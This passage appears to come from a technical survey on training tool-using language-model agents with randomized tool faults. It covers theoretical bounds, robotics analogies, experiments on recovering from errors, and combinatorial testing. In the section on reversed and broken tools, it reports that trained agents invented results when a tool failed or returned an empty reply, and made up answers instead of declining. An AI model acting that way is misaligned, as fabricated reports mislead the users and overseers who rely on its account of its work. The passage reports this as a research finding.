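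To show that the condition is needed, the paper describes a set of M environments in which the gap grows in proportion to H. The policy in effect starts by choosing one of M doors, and it cannot go back. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the others lead to no reward. The good door is different in each environment, and nothing visible beforehand shows which it is. The policy has to guess, so with ten doors it has a 90% chance of losing almost all the reward. An agent would be in this position if a silent fault mixed nine old addresses into a customer's record and the agent had to send the contract to one of the ten.

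This example is less damaging to randomization than it looks, because no policy has access to the necessary information, so no other training method would do better. The gap is large because it is measured against a policy that already knows the right door. A real agent can often get information before it acts, for example by checking which address the customer last wrote from, or by asking. D is infinite whether or not the agent has such options, so the condition is too strict to separate dangerous tools from manageable ones.

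Irreversible actions also make averages a poor guide to safety. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on robot safety, points out that extending domain randomization to maximize average reward while keeping average safety violations below a limit doesn't guarantee safety in the real environment. For example, if a shop tolerates one wrongly deleted record per hundred episodes, an agent could meet that limit by deleting nothing in 99 of 100 training environments and wrongly deleting a record in every episode of the last one. If that last environment is the shop's own software, the agent will wrongly delete a record in every conversation.

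Robots also take actions they can't undo. A fixed robot hand, for example, can't pick up a cube it has dropped. The difference is one of degree, because a person in the laboratory puts the cube back, whereas an agent's task is often to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email or issuing a refund.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing the software instead of the training. A trash folder or a delay before sending makes an action reversible for a while. Liu and colleagues also propose action shielding, in which a separate check blocks an unsafe call before it runs, and cite ShieldAgent, which does this using formal verification. They add that a simulated set of actions may not reflect all the constraints of the real tools, so a shield built in simulation could miss some dangerous calls.

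### One renamed field

In an infinite set, the chance of drawing exactly m⋆ is zero, so the policy can only practice in environments that resemble it. The third condition makes this practice useful by requiring that, near m⋆, the trained policy's total reward differ between any two environments by at most L times the distance between them.

A small change in friction usually has a small effect. If friction rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a sliding puck stops slightly earlier. Renaming a tool's field from `client_id` to `customer_id` changes only one word in a long description, but an agent that keeps sending the old name goes from success to failure on every task that needs the tool. The agent can't practice on a version halfway between the two names because none exists.

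Fickinger and colleagues need a similar assumption for their strongest result. It holds, they note, when smooth physics governs the simulators, but nothing comparable governs parameter names.

The theorem lets its user choose how to measure distance, so one could define the two versions of the tool as far apart. Reward would then no longer jump between neighbors, but m⋆ would have few neighbors left, so the probability ν(C_ε) would shrink and the bound would grow. Hu and colleagues criticize the theorem's dependence on this probability even for robots, because it becomes exponentially small when many quantities vary.

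However, the condition concerns the trained policy's reward, not the interface's wording. If the tool returns an error saying that `client_id` is no longer valid, a capable agent looks up the new name and tries again, losing a step or two but hardly any reward. Whether the same renaming breaks the condition can therefore depend on the agent. Silent faults are worse in this respect. If a refund tool starts to read amounts in dollars instead of cents, an agent that doesn't notice will refund 100 times the intended amount.

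Chen and colleagues construct a second hard case for large sets of environments without smoothness. At each step, the policy presses one of two buttons. The first gives a reward of 0.5 in every environment. The second gives 1 in one exceptional environment and less than 0.25 in all the others. The set has 4H + 5 environments for a task of H steps, so a 100-step task has 405. Pressing the second button once loses more than 0.25 in each of the 404 ordinary environments, or more than 101 in total. Discovering the better button in the exceptional environment gains at most 50. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the second button. If the real environment is the exceptional one, that policy gets 50 instead of 100, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.

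This case could plausibly arise in software. Suppose that an agent can confirm a stock count with a second tool, that the extra call reduces reward by 0.01, and that a wrong count reduces it by 1. Checking raises the expected reward only if more than one count in a hundred is stale. If training includes stale counts but they are rarer than that, the policy with the highest average reward across the training environments never checks, and it will do badly in a shop whose counts are often stale.

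Hu and colleagues analyze a method that avoids this problem by looking for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across environments, so a rare environment counts as much as a common one. In the example with two buttons, such a policy would try the second button a few times and accept a small loss in the ordinary environments. Their bound doesn't include the chance of sampling near m⋆, but it holds only for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Some machines meet those conditions, but ordinary software tools don't.

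### A short list of faults needs no smoothness

It would be easy to conclude that randomization suits physics because physics is continuous and doesn't suit software because its faults are discrete. The theorems don't support this. For a finite set of M environments with a finite D, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Gap} = O\!\left(D\,\sqrt{M^{3}\,H\,\log(M H)}\right)$$

This bound contains neither L nor a distance, so the policy still does well on long enough tasks even when the environments differ as much as one with a timeout and one with a renamed field.

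Sharp differences between environments can even help. If every pair of environments in the set produces clearly different results for at least one state and action, the policy can tell them apart in a few tries, and the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of H, which is much slower than the square root. An explicit error message is one such difference, since an agent can often identify the fault from it at once.

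An agent also fits one assumption better than most robots do. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a moving cart, all known bounds on the gap under domain randomization require, at a minimum, a finite number of actions. Motor commands usually vary continuously, but a tool call is text of limited length, so the number of possible calls is finite, though enormous.

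The factor M³ limits the usefulness of the finite bound, which is informative only if it is smaller than H, the largest possible gap. If D and the unknown constant are both set to 1 for illustration, the bound becomes informative at about 170 steps for 3 environments, 12,000 steps for 10 and 21 million steps for 100. NoisyAgent made about 11 tool calls in an average retail conversation. Ten tools, each either working or having one of five faults, give about 60 million combinations.

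The analogy can therefore break when there are too many possible faults, when the list of faults is incomplete, or when nobody can undo an action, but discreteness alone doesn't break it.

### What the policy can observe

Hu and colleagues also point out a limitation in the model of Chen and colleagues, where the policy sees the full current state and only the transition rule is hidden. Robots with cameras and agents with tools both see only part of the state.

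Loud faults fit the model fairly well because the agent reads the error message, but silent faults fit badly. For example, an agent that reads yesterday's stock count never sees the true one. Hu and colleagues allow for incomplete observations, but with random noise that differs at each step, so a policy can reduce its effect by combining many readings. The error in a stale count doesn't vary in this way, so repeating the call doesn't reveal it.

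The model also keeps one environment fixed for the whole episode. A parameter that stays renamed meets this requirement, as does a service that fails at random in 5% of calls, since the failure rate can be part of the transition rule. A service that breaks down in the middle of a conversation fits only if U includes an environment with that breakdown. Changes during an episode also matter in practice, since Akkaya's robot hand failed more often when the physics changed mid-trial.

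### What follows when a condition fails

The skeptic's argument is limited because the theorems only give an upper bound on the gap under certain conditions. If a condition fails, the bound no longer applies, but the gap may still be small. The two hard cases show that the conditions Chen and colleagues call necessary are needed for a guarantee that covers every set of environments. The randomized policy may still do well in a particular set that violates them.

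Robotics supports this reply. Peng's simulator varied 95 parameters, so the chance of drawing values close to the real ones was tiny, yet the policy succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm. The skeptic's test, applied strictly, would have offered no guarantee for that policy either. The theory therefore doesn't show that agents are worse candidates for randomization than robots. The two fields differ more in their evidence. Roboticists could do without a guarantee because they tested their policies on real machines, but the tests of ToolRL-DR and NoisyAgent used simulated faults, so they can't yet make up for the lack of one.

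The hard cases are also artificial. In one, the policy has no information before an irreversible choice, and in the other, more than 4H ordinary environments outweigh a single exception. Whether real software contains many such situations is an empirical question. The stock-count example suggests that the second kind may be fairly common, because checking for a rare fault takes extra effort even when the tool works.

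Developers can influence some of the quantities in the bound because they don't have to draw environments uniformly. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with enough records of the real system and under their assumptions, more than half of the fitted distribution ends up within any chosen distance of the truth. Dividing by ν(C_ε) would then at most double the first term of the bound. Companies often keep logs of tool calls that could serve as such records, but the logs must include the behavior in question. Logs from a month without an outage contain no information about how the service behaves during one.

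The theory also doesn't account for what a policy has learned before training starts. The policy constructed in the proof has no prior information beyond U. A language model, however, has been pretrained on manuals, error messages and bug reports, so it may respond sensibly to a fault that no training environment contained.

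## The case that fault training preserves recovery habits rather than covering faults

If pretraining on manuals and bug reports has already taught a language model how to respond to many software faults, trainers may not need to sample every kind of fault. A few injected faults could strengthen general habits the model already has, such as retrying a failed call, rereading a tool's description or checking a result against another source. They could also keep those habits from fading while the model trains on tools that always work.

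No single paper makes this whole argument. Zhou and colleagues claim that practice with difficult inputs taught their model to retry more persistently after errors it had never seen. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning in one environment lowered an agent's scores in others, and they call their search for training choices that limit this loss "prevention-focused". The remaining steps are inferences that the recovery habits come from pretraining and that injected faults therefore needn't cover the space of possible faults. If these inferences are right, training on clean examples should weaken an agent's recovery from errors, and training with disturbances should restore it to roughly its original level.

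### Recovery before and after clean training

The main results of AgentRobustBench allow a first check, because they include Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model from which both the clean training and ToolRL-DR began. Subtracting each model's runtime-error gap from its accuracy on the original tasks gives its accuracy after an error:

| Model | Original tasks | After a runtime error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
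| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Trained on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Clean training widened the gap by almost 8 points, while training with altered examples left it less than one point smaller than in the starting model. The 27% reduction that Zhou and colleagues report compares the two trained models, so most of the apparent gain may be robustness that clean training removed.

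ToolRL-DR looks somewhat better on accuracy. After a runtime error, the model trained on altered examples succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than the starting model, or on roughly 50 more of the 1,194 tests. But it also did 3.5 points better on the original tasks, so it seems to have become slightly better at using tools in general while remaining about as sensitive to errors as before.

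These differences are small compared with their margins of error, which are about 7 points in either direction. Zhou and colleagues report a significant difference between the two trained models, but their significance tests don't include the starting model.

Two other model families show a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation. ToolRL's clean training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the original tasks from 57.3% to 70.4%, while its accuracy after errors fell from 36.8% to 32.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the original tasks rose from 51.8% to 62.8%, and accuracy after errors fell from 34.4% to 33.2%. In both cases the gap grew mainly because the models improved on the original tasks but not after errors. The loss of existing ability was smaller, at about 1 to 4 points.

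Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, in which a model imitates example answers instead of trying its own, caused a much clearer loss of the ability to recover. The supervised counterpart of ToolRL, trained from the same 3-billion-parameter starting model, solved 59.8% of the original tasks. After a runtime error, it solved only about 2%, compared with 37.1% for the starting model.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. MUA-RL, a method that trains agents in longer conversations with simulated users, produced an 8-billion-parameter model that succeeded after 44.9% of errors, against 38.0% for plain Qwen3-8B. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 46.5%, against 37.7%, but the 14-billion-parameter version did worse, at 42.6% against 49.9%. Longer conversations may give a model some practice with calls that go wrong, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

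One experiment separates general practice from practice on the fault being tested. A model trained only on observation and action perturbations scored 23.0% on reward perturbations, up from 18.8% after clean training. With a training set of the same size that also included reward perturbations, the score was 30.3%. A little over a third of the total improvement came without any practice on the tested type, so general habits transfer to some extent.

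### What training in one environment does to the others

If clean training weakens habits, the effect should also appear when an agent moves between environments that have nothing to do with broken tools. Liu, Guan and colleagues studied this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and four text-based environments:

- WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find a product that fits a description.
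- ALFWorld is a household in which it does chores such as slicing an apple.
- SciWorld is a laboratory in which it carries out experiments.
- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld or WebShop, so the researchers first fine-tuned it with supervised learning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained it with GRPO in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the other three, using three random seeds for every experiment.

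Each agent improved in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. Training in ALFWorld raised success there by 60.6 points but lowered success in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, even though both involve moving objects around rooms.

The size of the loss depended on the training environment. Agents trained in SciWorld kept the most ability elsewhere, followed by those trained in Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu, Guan and colleagues link this order to how much text the agent reads at each step and how much planning a task takes. The text averaged 1,572 characters per step in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the others. The researchers estimated planning from the number of steps in an attempt, counting failed attempts as 50. WebShop averaged 33.9 steps and the others between 42.0 and 44.0. Realism mattered less, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved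 more ability than ALFWorld, a simulated household.

Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and the researchers call it indicative. They also classify ALFWorld's 42.0 steps as medium and SciWorld's 43.5 as high, which is hard to defend with so few cases.

They then changed the first property directly. In about half of the training attempts, they added a little irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue. The goals, the available actions and the rewards stayed the same. The table gives the average success rate in the three environments where the agent had not trained:

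| Training environment | Before this training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The irrelevant text raised the averages by 7%, 33% and 6% in relative terms. It recovered almost all of the loss from WebShop training, but only about a third of the loss from Sokoban training and a sixth from ALFWorld training. No average rose above its starting level, as one would expect if randomization mostly preserves what a model can already do.

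A second set of runs began from a model with only 20 steps of WebShop training. Combined scores in other environments rose again, but success in Sokoban fell in both runs that tested it.

Liu, Guan and colleagues take this as causal evidence that richer text preserves ability. But the added text varied from one attempt to the next, so its variety could explain the benefit just as well as its quantity. The experiment is closer to Tobin's random table colors than to a tool fault, because the agent only has to ignore the added text and never has to recover from anything.

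Other training choices had larger effects. The agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning before each action, but only 1.0% of the time without that step. The supervised preparation reduced later losses in the environments it included but made Sokoban, which it left out, more vulnerable. WebShop training lowered success in Sokoban from 14.1% to 9.0% after that preparation, while success stayed at about 12.5% without it. This is an argument for preparation that covers many environments.

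### Practice that carries over and practice that misleads

In a similar study, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found small gains where Liu, Guan and colleagues found losses. They also used GRPO, training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each agent trained in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game) or BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms). Its score was an average over eight attempts per task.

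In environments where they hadn't trained, the agents improved by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. The larger model improved in 15 of the 20 combinations of training and test environment. The contrast with the other study may be due to the starting models. Xi and colleagues began with unmodified models, whereas Liu, Guan and colleagues began with models that had recently practiced in some of the test environments and so had newly learned skills to lose.

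The case studies of Xi and colleagues indicate that the habit of writing focused search queries transfers between environments. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar and then choose from a page of irrelevant products. The trained model searched for the key details and picked the right item.

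Transfer in the other direction is less reliable. An agent trained in ALFWorld and tested in SearchQA kept sending nearly identical searches and giving the same wrong answer until it failed. An agent trained in SearchQA also failed on its first attempt at the same question, but then made its query more specific and found the answer. Both agents tried again, but the successful one had learned to change its query in response to poor results. ALFWorld may offer little practice at this, because it answers every invalid action with the same message, "Nothing happens."

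Some training environments can teach harmful habits. BabyAI tells the agent which actions are available at each step. After training there, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.3 in WebShop, down from 28.6. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's dependence on that list. However, the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

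The study also casts doubt on whether trained agents check their results, one of the most important habits for catching silent faults. Xi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. In every setting, more than 10% of failures involved what they call confirmation bias, in which the agent settles on an answer without verifying it. An agent that doesn't check its results won't notice a stale stock count. The classification covers only trained agents, so we can't tell from it whether training caused the problem or failed to fix it.

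### When the order of the tools is reversed

Unlike those two studies, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered the tools inside an environment, a simulated map service whose 12 tools look up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks, either by supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The tools' rules stayed fixed during training. The researchers then tested the agents on 880 tasks while changing the requests, the tools or the results, a setting they call OpenAgent.

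The agent trained by reinforcement learning adapted well to local changes. When a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the agent switched to the replacement. The supervised agent often treated the same message as a success and invented a result. When the description of a price tool gave a new discount, the reinforcement-learning agent usually applied it, while the supervised agent was more likely to use the discount it had seen in training.

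Both did worse when a tool failed silently, returning an empty result without an error, and the problem got worse with further training. This is the most direct evidence from Lv and colleagues that clean training weakens recovery.

Reversing the order in which tools depend on each other sharply reduced both agents' accuracy. For example, an agent that needed a place's coordinates to look up its phone number during training might need the phone number to get the coordinates in the test. The documentation described the new order, but both agents often acted as if the old one still applied. Lv and colleagues conclude that both agents had memorized a sequence of actions. So an agent can follow a correction in a tool's reply and still fail to reread the documentation when its whole plan needs to change.

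The agents also failed when a necessary tool broke permanently and had no alternative. The supervised agent gave an answer as though nothing had happened. The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually noted that the tool seemed unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suspect the reward caused this, because it assumed that every task had a solution and gave the agent no credit for declining.

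### What altered examples repaired

To repair the supervised agent, Lv and colleagues mixed altered examples into its training data, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. About 30% of the examples were altered, in one of three ways:

1. Correction examples insert an unexpected reply, such as a notice that a value is out of date, followed by the right corrective call.
2. Refusal examples insert a permanent failure, after which the agent states that it can't complete the task.
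3. Rewording examples change the names and descriptions of tools but not what they do.

The researchers tested the method on four difficult changes: a tool that keeps its familiar name but has a new description forbidding its use, the redirected call, the reversed order and the permanent failure. The first three columns of numbers below give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a baseline on unchanged tasks. The last gives the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly declined.

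| Training | Familiar name, new description | Redirected call | Reversed order | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Clean examples only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With all three kinds | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| With corrections only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With refusals only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With rewording only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |

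The results for redirected calls and reversed order fit the idea that altered examples preserve existing habits. Clean training made the losses three to five times larger, and the altered examples brought them back to about the level of the untrained model. (An untrained model may have a small loss partly because it solves fewer ordinary tasks in the first place, so this comparison is rough.)

Refusal doesn't fit this explanation, because the untrained model declined only 12.2% of the impossible tasks, so the rise to 99.6% was mostly a new ability. The refusal examples produced the entire rise but did little for the other tests. Correction examples repaired the redirected calls but left refusal at 1.7%. If the model had a single general habit of recovering from trouble, each kind of practice should have helped with the others.

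Trainers would then still need a list to cover, but it could list responses instead of faults. Correcting a call, rereading a description and giving up honestly might be enough for hundreds of different faults. This is an inference from one small experiment, and Lv and colleagues don't propose it.

Two of the four tests are also close to the training data, because the correction examples include redirected calls and the refusal examples include permanent failures. Lv and colleagues state that they generated the alterations without knowing the variations in the test set, but good results on those two tests may still reflect coverage.

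Reversing the order of the tools is a better test of transfer, because none of the altered examples changes that order. Rewording alone reduced the loss from 28.0 points to 10.6. Lv and colleagues explain that when tool names keep changing, an agent can't rely on them and has to read what each tool does. This result is the strongest support for the habit explanation among the experiments described here, because practice with one kind of change reduced a failure of a different kind. Lv and colleagues tried the method only with supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether it would also help the agent trained by reinforcement learning, which failed the same test.

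## Can the space of tool faults be sampled broadly enough?

Lv and colleagues needed only three kinds of altered example, but someone had to choose them. Domain randomization always depends on such a choice, because a training program can sample only from what its designers include. Roboticists specify physical quantities and a range for each, whereas people who train agents have to list the ways software can go wrong, and no one knows when that list is complete.

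### Ranges for physics, lists for faults

When Peng and colleagues varied the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5, they included every value in between without having to think of each one. Friction values also have a natural distance between them, so practice at one value helps at nearby values.

Researchers don't agree on the corresponding axes for tool faults. Zhou and colleagues sort their perturbations by which part of the decision process changes. NoisyAgent classifies disturbances by whether they come from the user or from a tool. Both schemes are reasonable, but neither defines a distance between faults such as a timeout and a stale price.

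The full list of tool faults is also unknown. While collecting bug reports for their 22 types, Zhou and colleagues found eight more kinds of failure that didn't fit their scheme or needed live software to reproduce. Some are mistakes by the model, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Others are silent faults, where a tool reports success without changing anything, returns an old copy of the data, or returns plausible but incorrect data. The benchmark's six runtime errors leave these out. Zhou and colleagues plan to add the eight in later versions, but a further search could turn up more.

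Developers can already generate working tools at random, so the difficulty lies in sampling the faults. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes a system called RandomWorld that generates such tools. It starts from 73 basic types of data, such as a month name, a hotel rating or a price. RandomWorld picks input and output types for a new tool, and a language model invents a name and description to match. When an agent calls the tool, the program draws a random value of the right type and stores it, so that the same call always gives the same answer. Sullivan and colleagues generated 550 tools and combined them into 12,000 training environments. Agents trained on them improved on several tests of tool use, and more generated data gave better results.

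RandomWorld varies what tools do but never introduces faults. Each tool always returns a value of its declared type, and the agent gets an error message only if its own input has the wrong type. Sullivan and colleagues present this reliability as an advantage, because the program relies on it to compute the correct answer to each task. Adding faults would require a second generator, and someone would have to decide which faults it can produce.

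### Counting the combinations

Suppose that designers do settle on a list of eight fault types, and that a task takes 30 tool calls. The number of ways to place k faults in the task is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 calls, multiplied by 8 for each chosen call:

$$\binom{30}{k}\cdot 8^{k}$$

| Faults in the task | Ways to choose the calls | Ways to choose the types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
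| 1 | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| 2 | 435 | 64 | 27,840 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 512 | 2,078,720 |

With 12,000 training episodes, as many as RandomWorld has environments, a trainer could repeat each individual fault 50 times. If each episode instead tested one combination of faults, those episodes would cover at most 43% of the pairs or about 0.6% of the triples.

These totals count each fault type as a single case, which is wrong for silent faults. RandomWorld draws prices between 1 and 5,000, rounded to two decimal places, so a tool that returns a wrong price could return any of 499,900 wrong values. Many of them are interchangeable, but a price that is off by one cent and one that is off by a factor of 100 probably aren't.

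The number of possible tool faults doesn't by itself make software harder to sample than physics. If each of a task's 30 tool calls can either work or fail in one of eight ways, there are 9³⁰ possible patterns of success and failure, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸. Peng's simulator had 95 parameters, so even with only two settings for each it would have 2⁹⁵ versions, or about 4.0 × 10²⁸. The policy trained in it still worked on the real robot arm.

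### Robots and the problem of many dimensions

Robotics has a version of this problem, the exponentially small chance of a close match that Hu and colleagues criticize in the formal bound. Suppose a simulated value counts as close if it falls in the correct tenth of its range, and an episode matches only if every parameter is close. With one parameter, a tenth of episodes match. With ten parameters, one episode in ten billion matches, and with 95 a trainer would in practice never see a match.

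Hu and colleagues conclude that engineers who use randomization must choose the distribution carefully, using strong prior knowledge of the real system. Roboticists often get that knowledge through calibration, as Akkaya and colleagues did before widening their ranges.

Peng's result also indicates that a training episode needn't be close to the real system in every parameter. Success depended heavily on varying delay and sensor noise and much less on varying the masses, so the effective number of dimensions was smaller than 95. The same may be true of software tasks. If an agent never uses the result of its fourth call, it doesn't matter whether that result was stale. But roboticists found which parameters mattered by holding them fixed one at a time, which works only for parameters they had already thought to vary.

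### Fitting the faults to production logs

When engineers have records from the real system, they can let the records choose the distribution. This is offline domain randomization, the method that Fickinger and colleagues analyze. The records consist of N transitions, each with a situation s, an action a and the situation s′ that followed. For a candidate distribution p over simulator settings ξ, the method computes how probable the recorded outcomes would have been, and it keeps the candidate that makes them most probable:

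$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[P_{\xi}(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\big]$$

Here P_ξ is the probability of the recorded outcome in a simulator with settings ξ. In robotics, p is usually a bell curve for each physical quantity, and the fit adjusts its center and width. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO, a version of this method, gave better transfer than uniform ranges in earlier experiments.

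A company with logs of its agents' tool calls could try the same. The bell curve is only a modeling choice, so a table of fault probabilities could replace it if the table met the other assumptions. The logs would be much better than guesswork because they would show how often each loud fault occurs, the exact wording of real error messages, and which tools tend to fail together.

Matching real-world frequencies in training would be less useful for tool faults than for a robot's friction. If each call independently has a 0.2% chance of timing out, only about 6% of 30-call tasks contain a timeout, so an agent trained at the real rate would see none in 94% of its episodes. Trainers have to exaggerate rare events, as NoisyAgent did by disturbing up to half of all attempts. Friction is present in every episode, so fitting it to real conditions doesn't make it rare.

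Some information never reaches the logs. Suppose an order search returns at most 50 results without indicating that there are more. If no customer in the records has more than 50 orders, a working search and a truncated one would produce identical logs. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the fit approaches a set of distributions that explain the records equally well, and more records of the same kind can't narrow the set. They describe this as a minimum information requirement that no method can avoid. The logs also depend on the agent's habits, because a tool it rarely calls leaves few records.

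Silent faults are hard to identify even when they occur in the logs. A stale stock count looks like any other count, so fitting could identify it only if the records also contained the true count, perhaps from a later stocktake or a customer's complaint. All the guarantees also require a process that stays the same over time, so they no longer hold when a provider releases a new version of a tool.

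The method assumes that every recorded outcome has positive probability under the candidate distributions. A response in a format that none of the simulated tools can produce has probability zero, so the fit fails. An engineer could collect these responses to identify faults missing from the simulation. This would catch a new error message but miss a wrong price in the usual format, because a working tool could also have returned it.

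### Testing without trying everything

The best reply to the counting argument comes from software testers, who faced this problem long before language models existed. Testers can't try every combination of inputs, but they may not need to if most failures depend on only a few inputs at a time.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, tested this idea with 329 error reports from a large data system under development at a NASA center. For each report they counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger the failure. If a microwave oven fails only at high power and with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two. They compared the results with earlier studies:

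- In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions.
- In bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none required more than six.
- In planning software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, tests of all pairs found over 80% of the errors in correctness or in reaching a solution, but only about half of the errors in the engine and interfaces.

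Across all the software they reviewed, failures involved at most four to six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute where Kuhn works, calls this the interaction rule. If no failure requires more than t conditions, then tests that cover every combination of t conditions are in effect exhaustive.

Such a set can be surprisingly small, because one test covers many combinations at once. A covering array is a table that arranges this. Each row is a test and each column a factor, meaning something that can vary. In any t columns, every combination of values appears in at least one row. Here is an array for three tools that can each work or fail, with t = 2:

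| Test | Order search | Stock check | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | works | works |
| B | works | fails | fails |
| C | fails | works | fails |
| D | fails | fails | works |

Any two columns contain all four combinations, so four tests cover every pair, whereas covering every full pattern takes eight. The reduction grows quickly with size. In the 30-call task, each call is a factor with nine levels, one for working and eight for the faults. Two columns have 9 × 9 = 81 combinations, and each row contains only one of them, so the array needs at least 81 rows. Thirty columns need more than that, because 81 rows can cover all pairs among at most ten such columns.

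The true minimum for 30 columns is therefore higher, and finding such minimums is hard. For 20 factors with ten levels, covering all pairs takes at least 100 rows, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that did it in 180. An array of around that size for the 30-call task would still be far smaller than the 27,840 pairs of faults or the 4.2 × 10²⁸ patterns. A trainer with 12,000 episodes could repeat 180 rows more than 60 times. Covering all triples takes at least 729 rows, and covering all combinations of six takes at least 531,441.

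### Why the testers' answer is weaker for agents

The rows of a compact array would be useless as training episodes. Each level typically appears about equally often in a column, so roughly eight of every nine entries are faults, and an agent would face about 27 failed calls out of 30. Compact arrays save tests by covering many combinations in each one, which works when the levels are ordinary settings and the program keeps running. An agent whose tools nearly all fail can't complete the task, and its failure can't be traced to a particular fault. NoisyAgent did worse with disturbances in every attempt than with none.

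Faults can be spread across episodes, but covering their combinations takes many episodes. An episode with at most six faults includes at most 15 pairs, so covering all 27,840 pairs takes at least 1,856 episodes. Covering all triples takes at least 103,936. Covering pairs is therefore practical, but covering larger combinations soon becomes impractical.

The array's columns also aren't fixed for an agent. In a web browser test, the operating system is a factor whatever the other settings are, but in an agent's task, the fourteenth call exists only because of what happened in the first thirteen. If the order search times out early on, the agent may ask the customer for an order number instead, and the call that the array had scheduled to return a stale price never happens. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, and they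 mention the Mars Pathfinder, whose software deadlocked after a complex series of events.

Testing tools can exclude impossible combinations, according to IEEE's overview *Combinatorial Testing*, but the tester has to know in advance which combinations are impossible. For a language-model agent, that depends on the agent's own choices, and training changes those choices.

Letting the covering array's columns stand for tools instead of calls solves part of the problem. A trainer can decide before the episode that the stock tool will return old data throughout and that the refund tool will have a renamed parameter. For ten tools with six states each, covering every pair of states for every two tools takes at least 36 episodes. This works well for persistent faults, but it doesn't schedule faults that begin midway through an episode. An episode also covers a pair of faulty tools only if the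 agent calls both, which the trainer can check afterwards. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes ways to measure the share of combinations that any set of tests includes, whether or not it began as a covering array.

No arrangement of rows helps with a fault that isn't on the list. *Conversations*, an interview on these methods in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, makes the same point about ordinary testing: it works only if the tester has first identified the factors and their possible values. Adding a ninth fault type raises the minimum only from 81 rows to 100, but if nobody thinks of that type, no row contains it. The interaction rule limits how many listed conditions a tester must combine, but not how long the list should be.

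The evidence for the rule also comes from conventional programs, and from failures that had already been found and documented. It is an open question whether language models fail through equally small combinations. Zhou and colleagues tested one combination, a misspelled request with a misleading tool description, and accuracy was 6.9% both with the misleading description alone and with the two together. That agrees with the rule, but accuracy with the description alone was already so low that the misspelling could hardly have reduced it further. However, repeating the same timeout up to three times did far more damage than a single timeout.

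### Faults that call for the same response

Kuhn and colleagues also reduce the number of tests when an input has too many possible values. The tester divides the values into equivalence classes, assuming that if the program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles the others too. For example, if a program treats all temperatures between 1 and 100 degrees alike, the tester doesn't need to try every one.

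The same idea could apply to faults. An agent that repeats a call after a timeout would probably also repeat it after a server error, because the right action is the same. If the eight fault types fell into three such classes, the number of ways to place two faults would drop from 27,840 to 3,915, and the number of ways to place three would drop from about 2 million to 109,620. A new type of fault might also belong to an existing class, so an agent could handle an error message that no trainer has seen by reacting as it does to a timeout.

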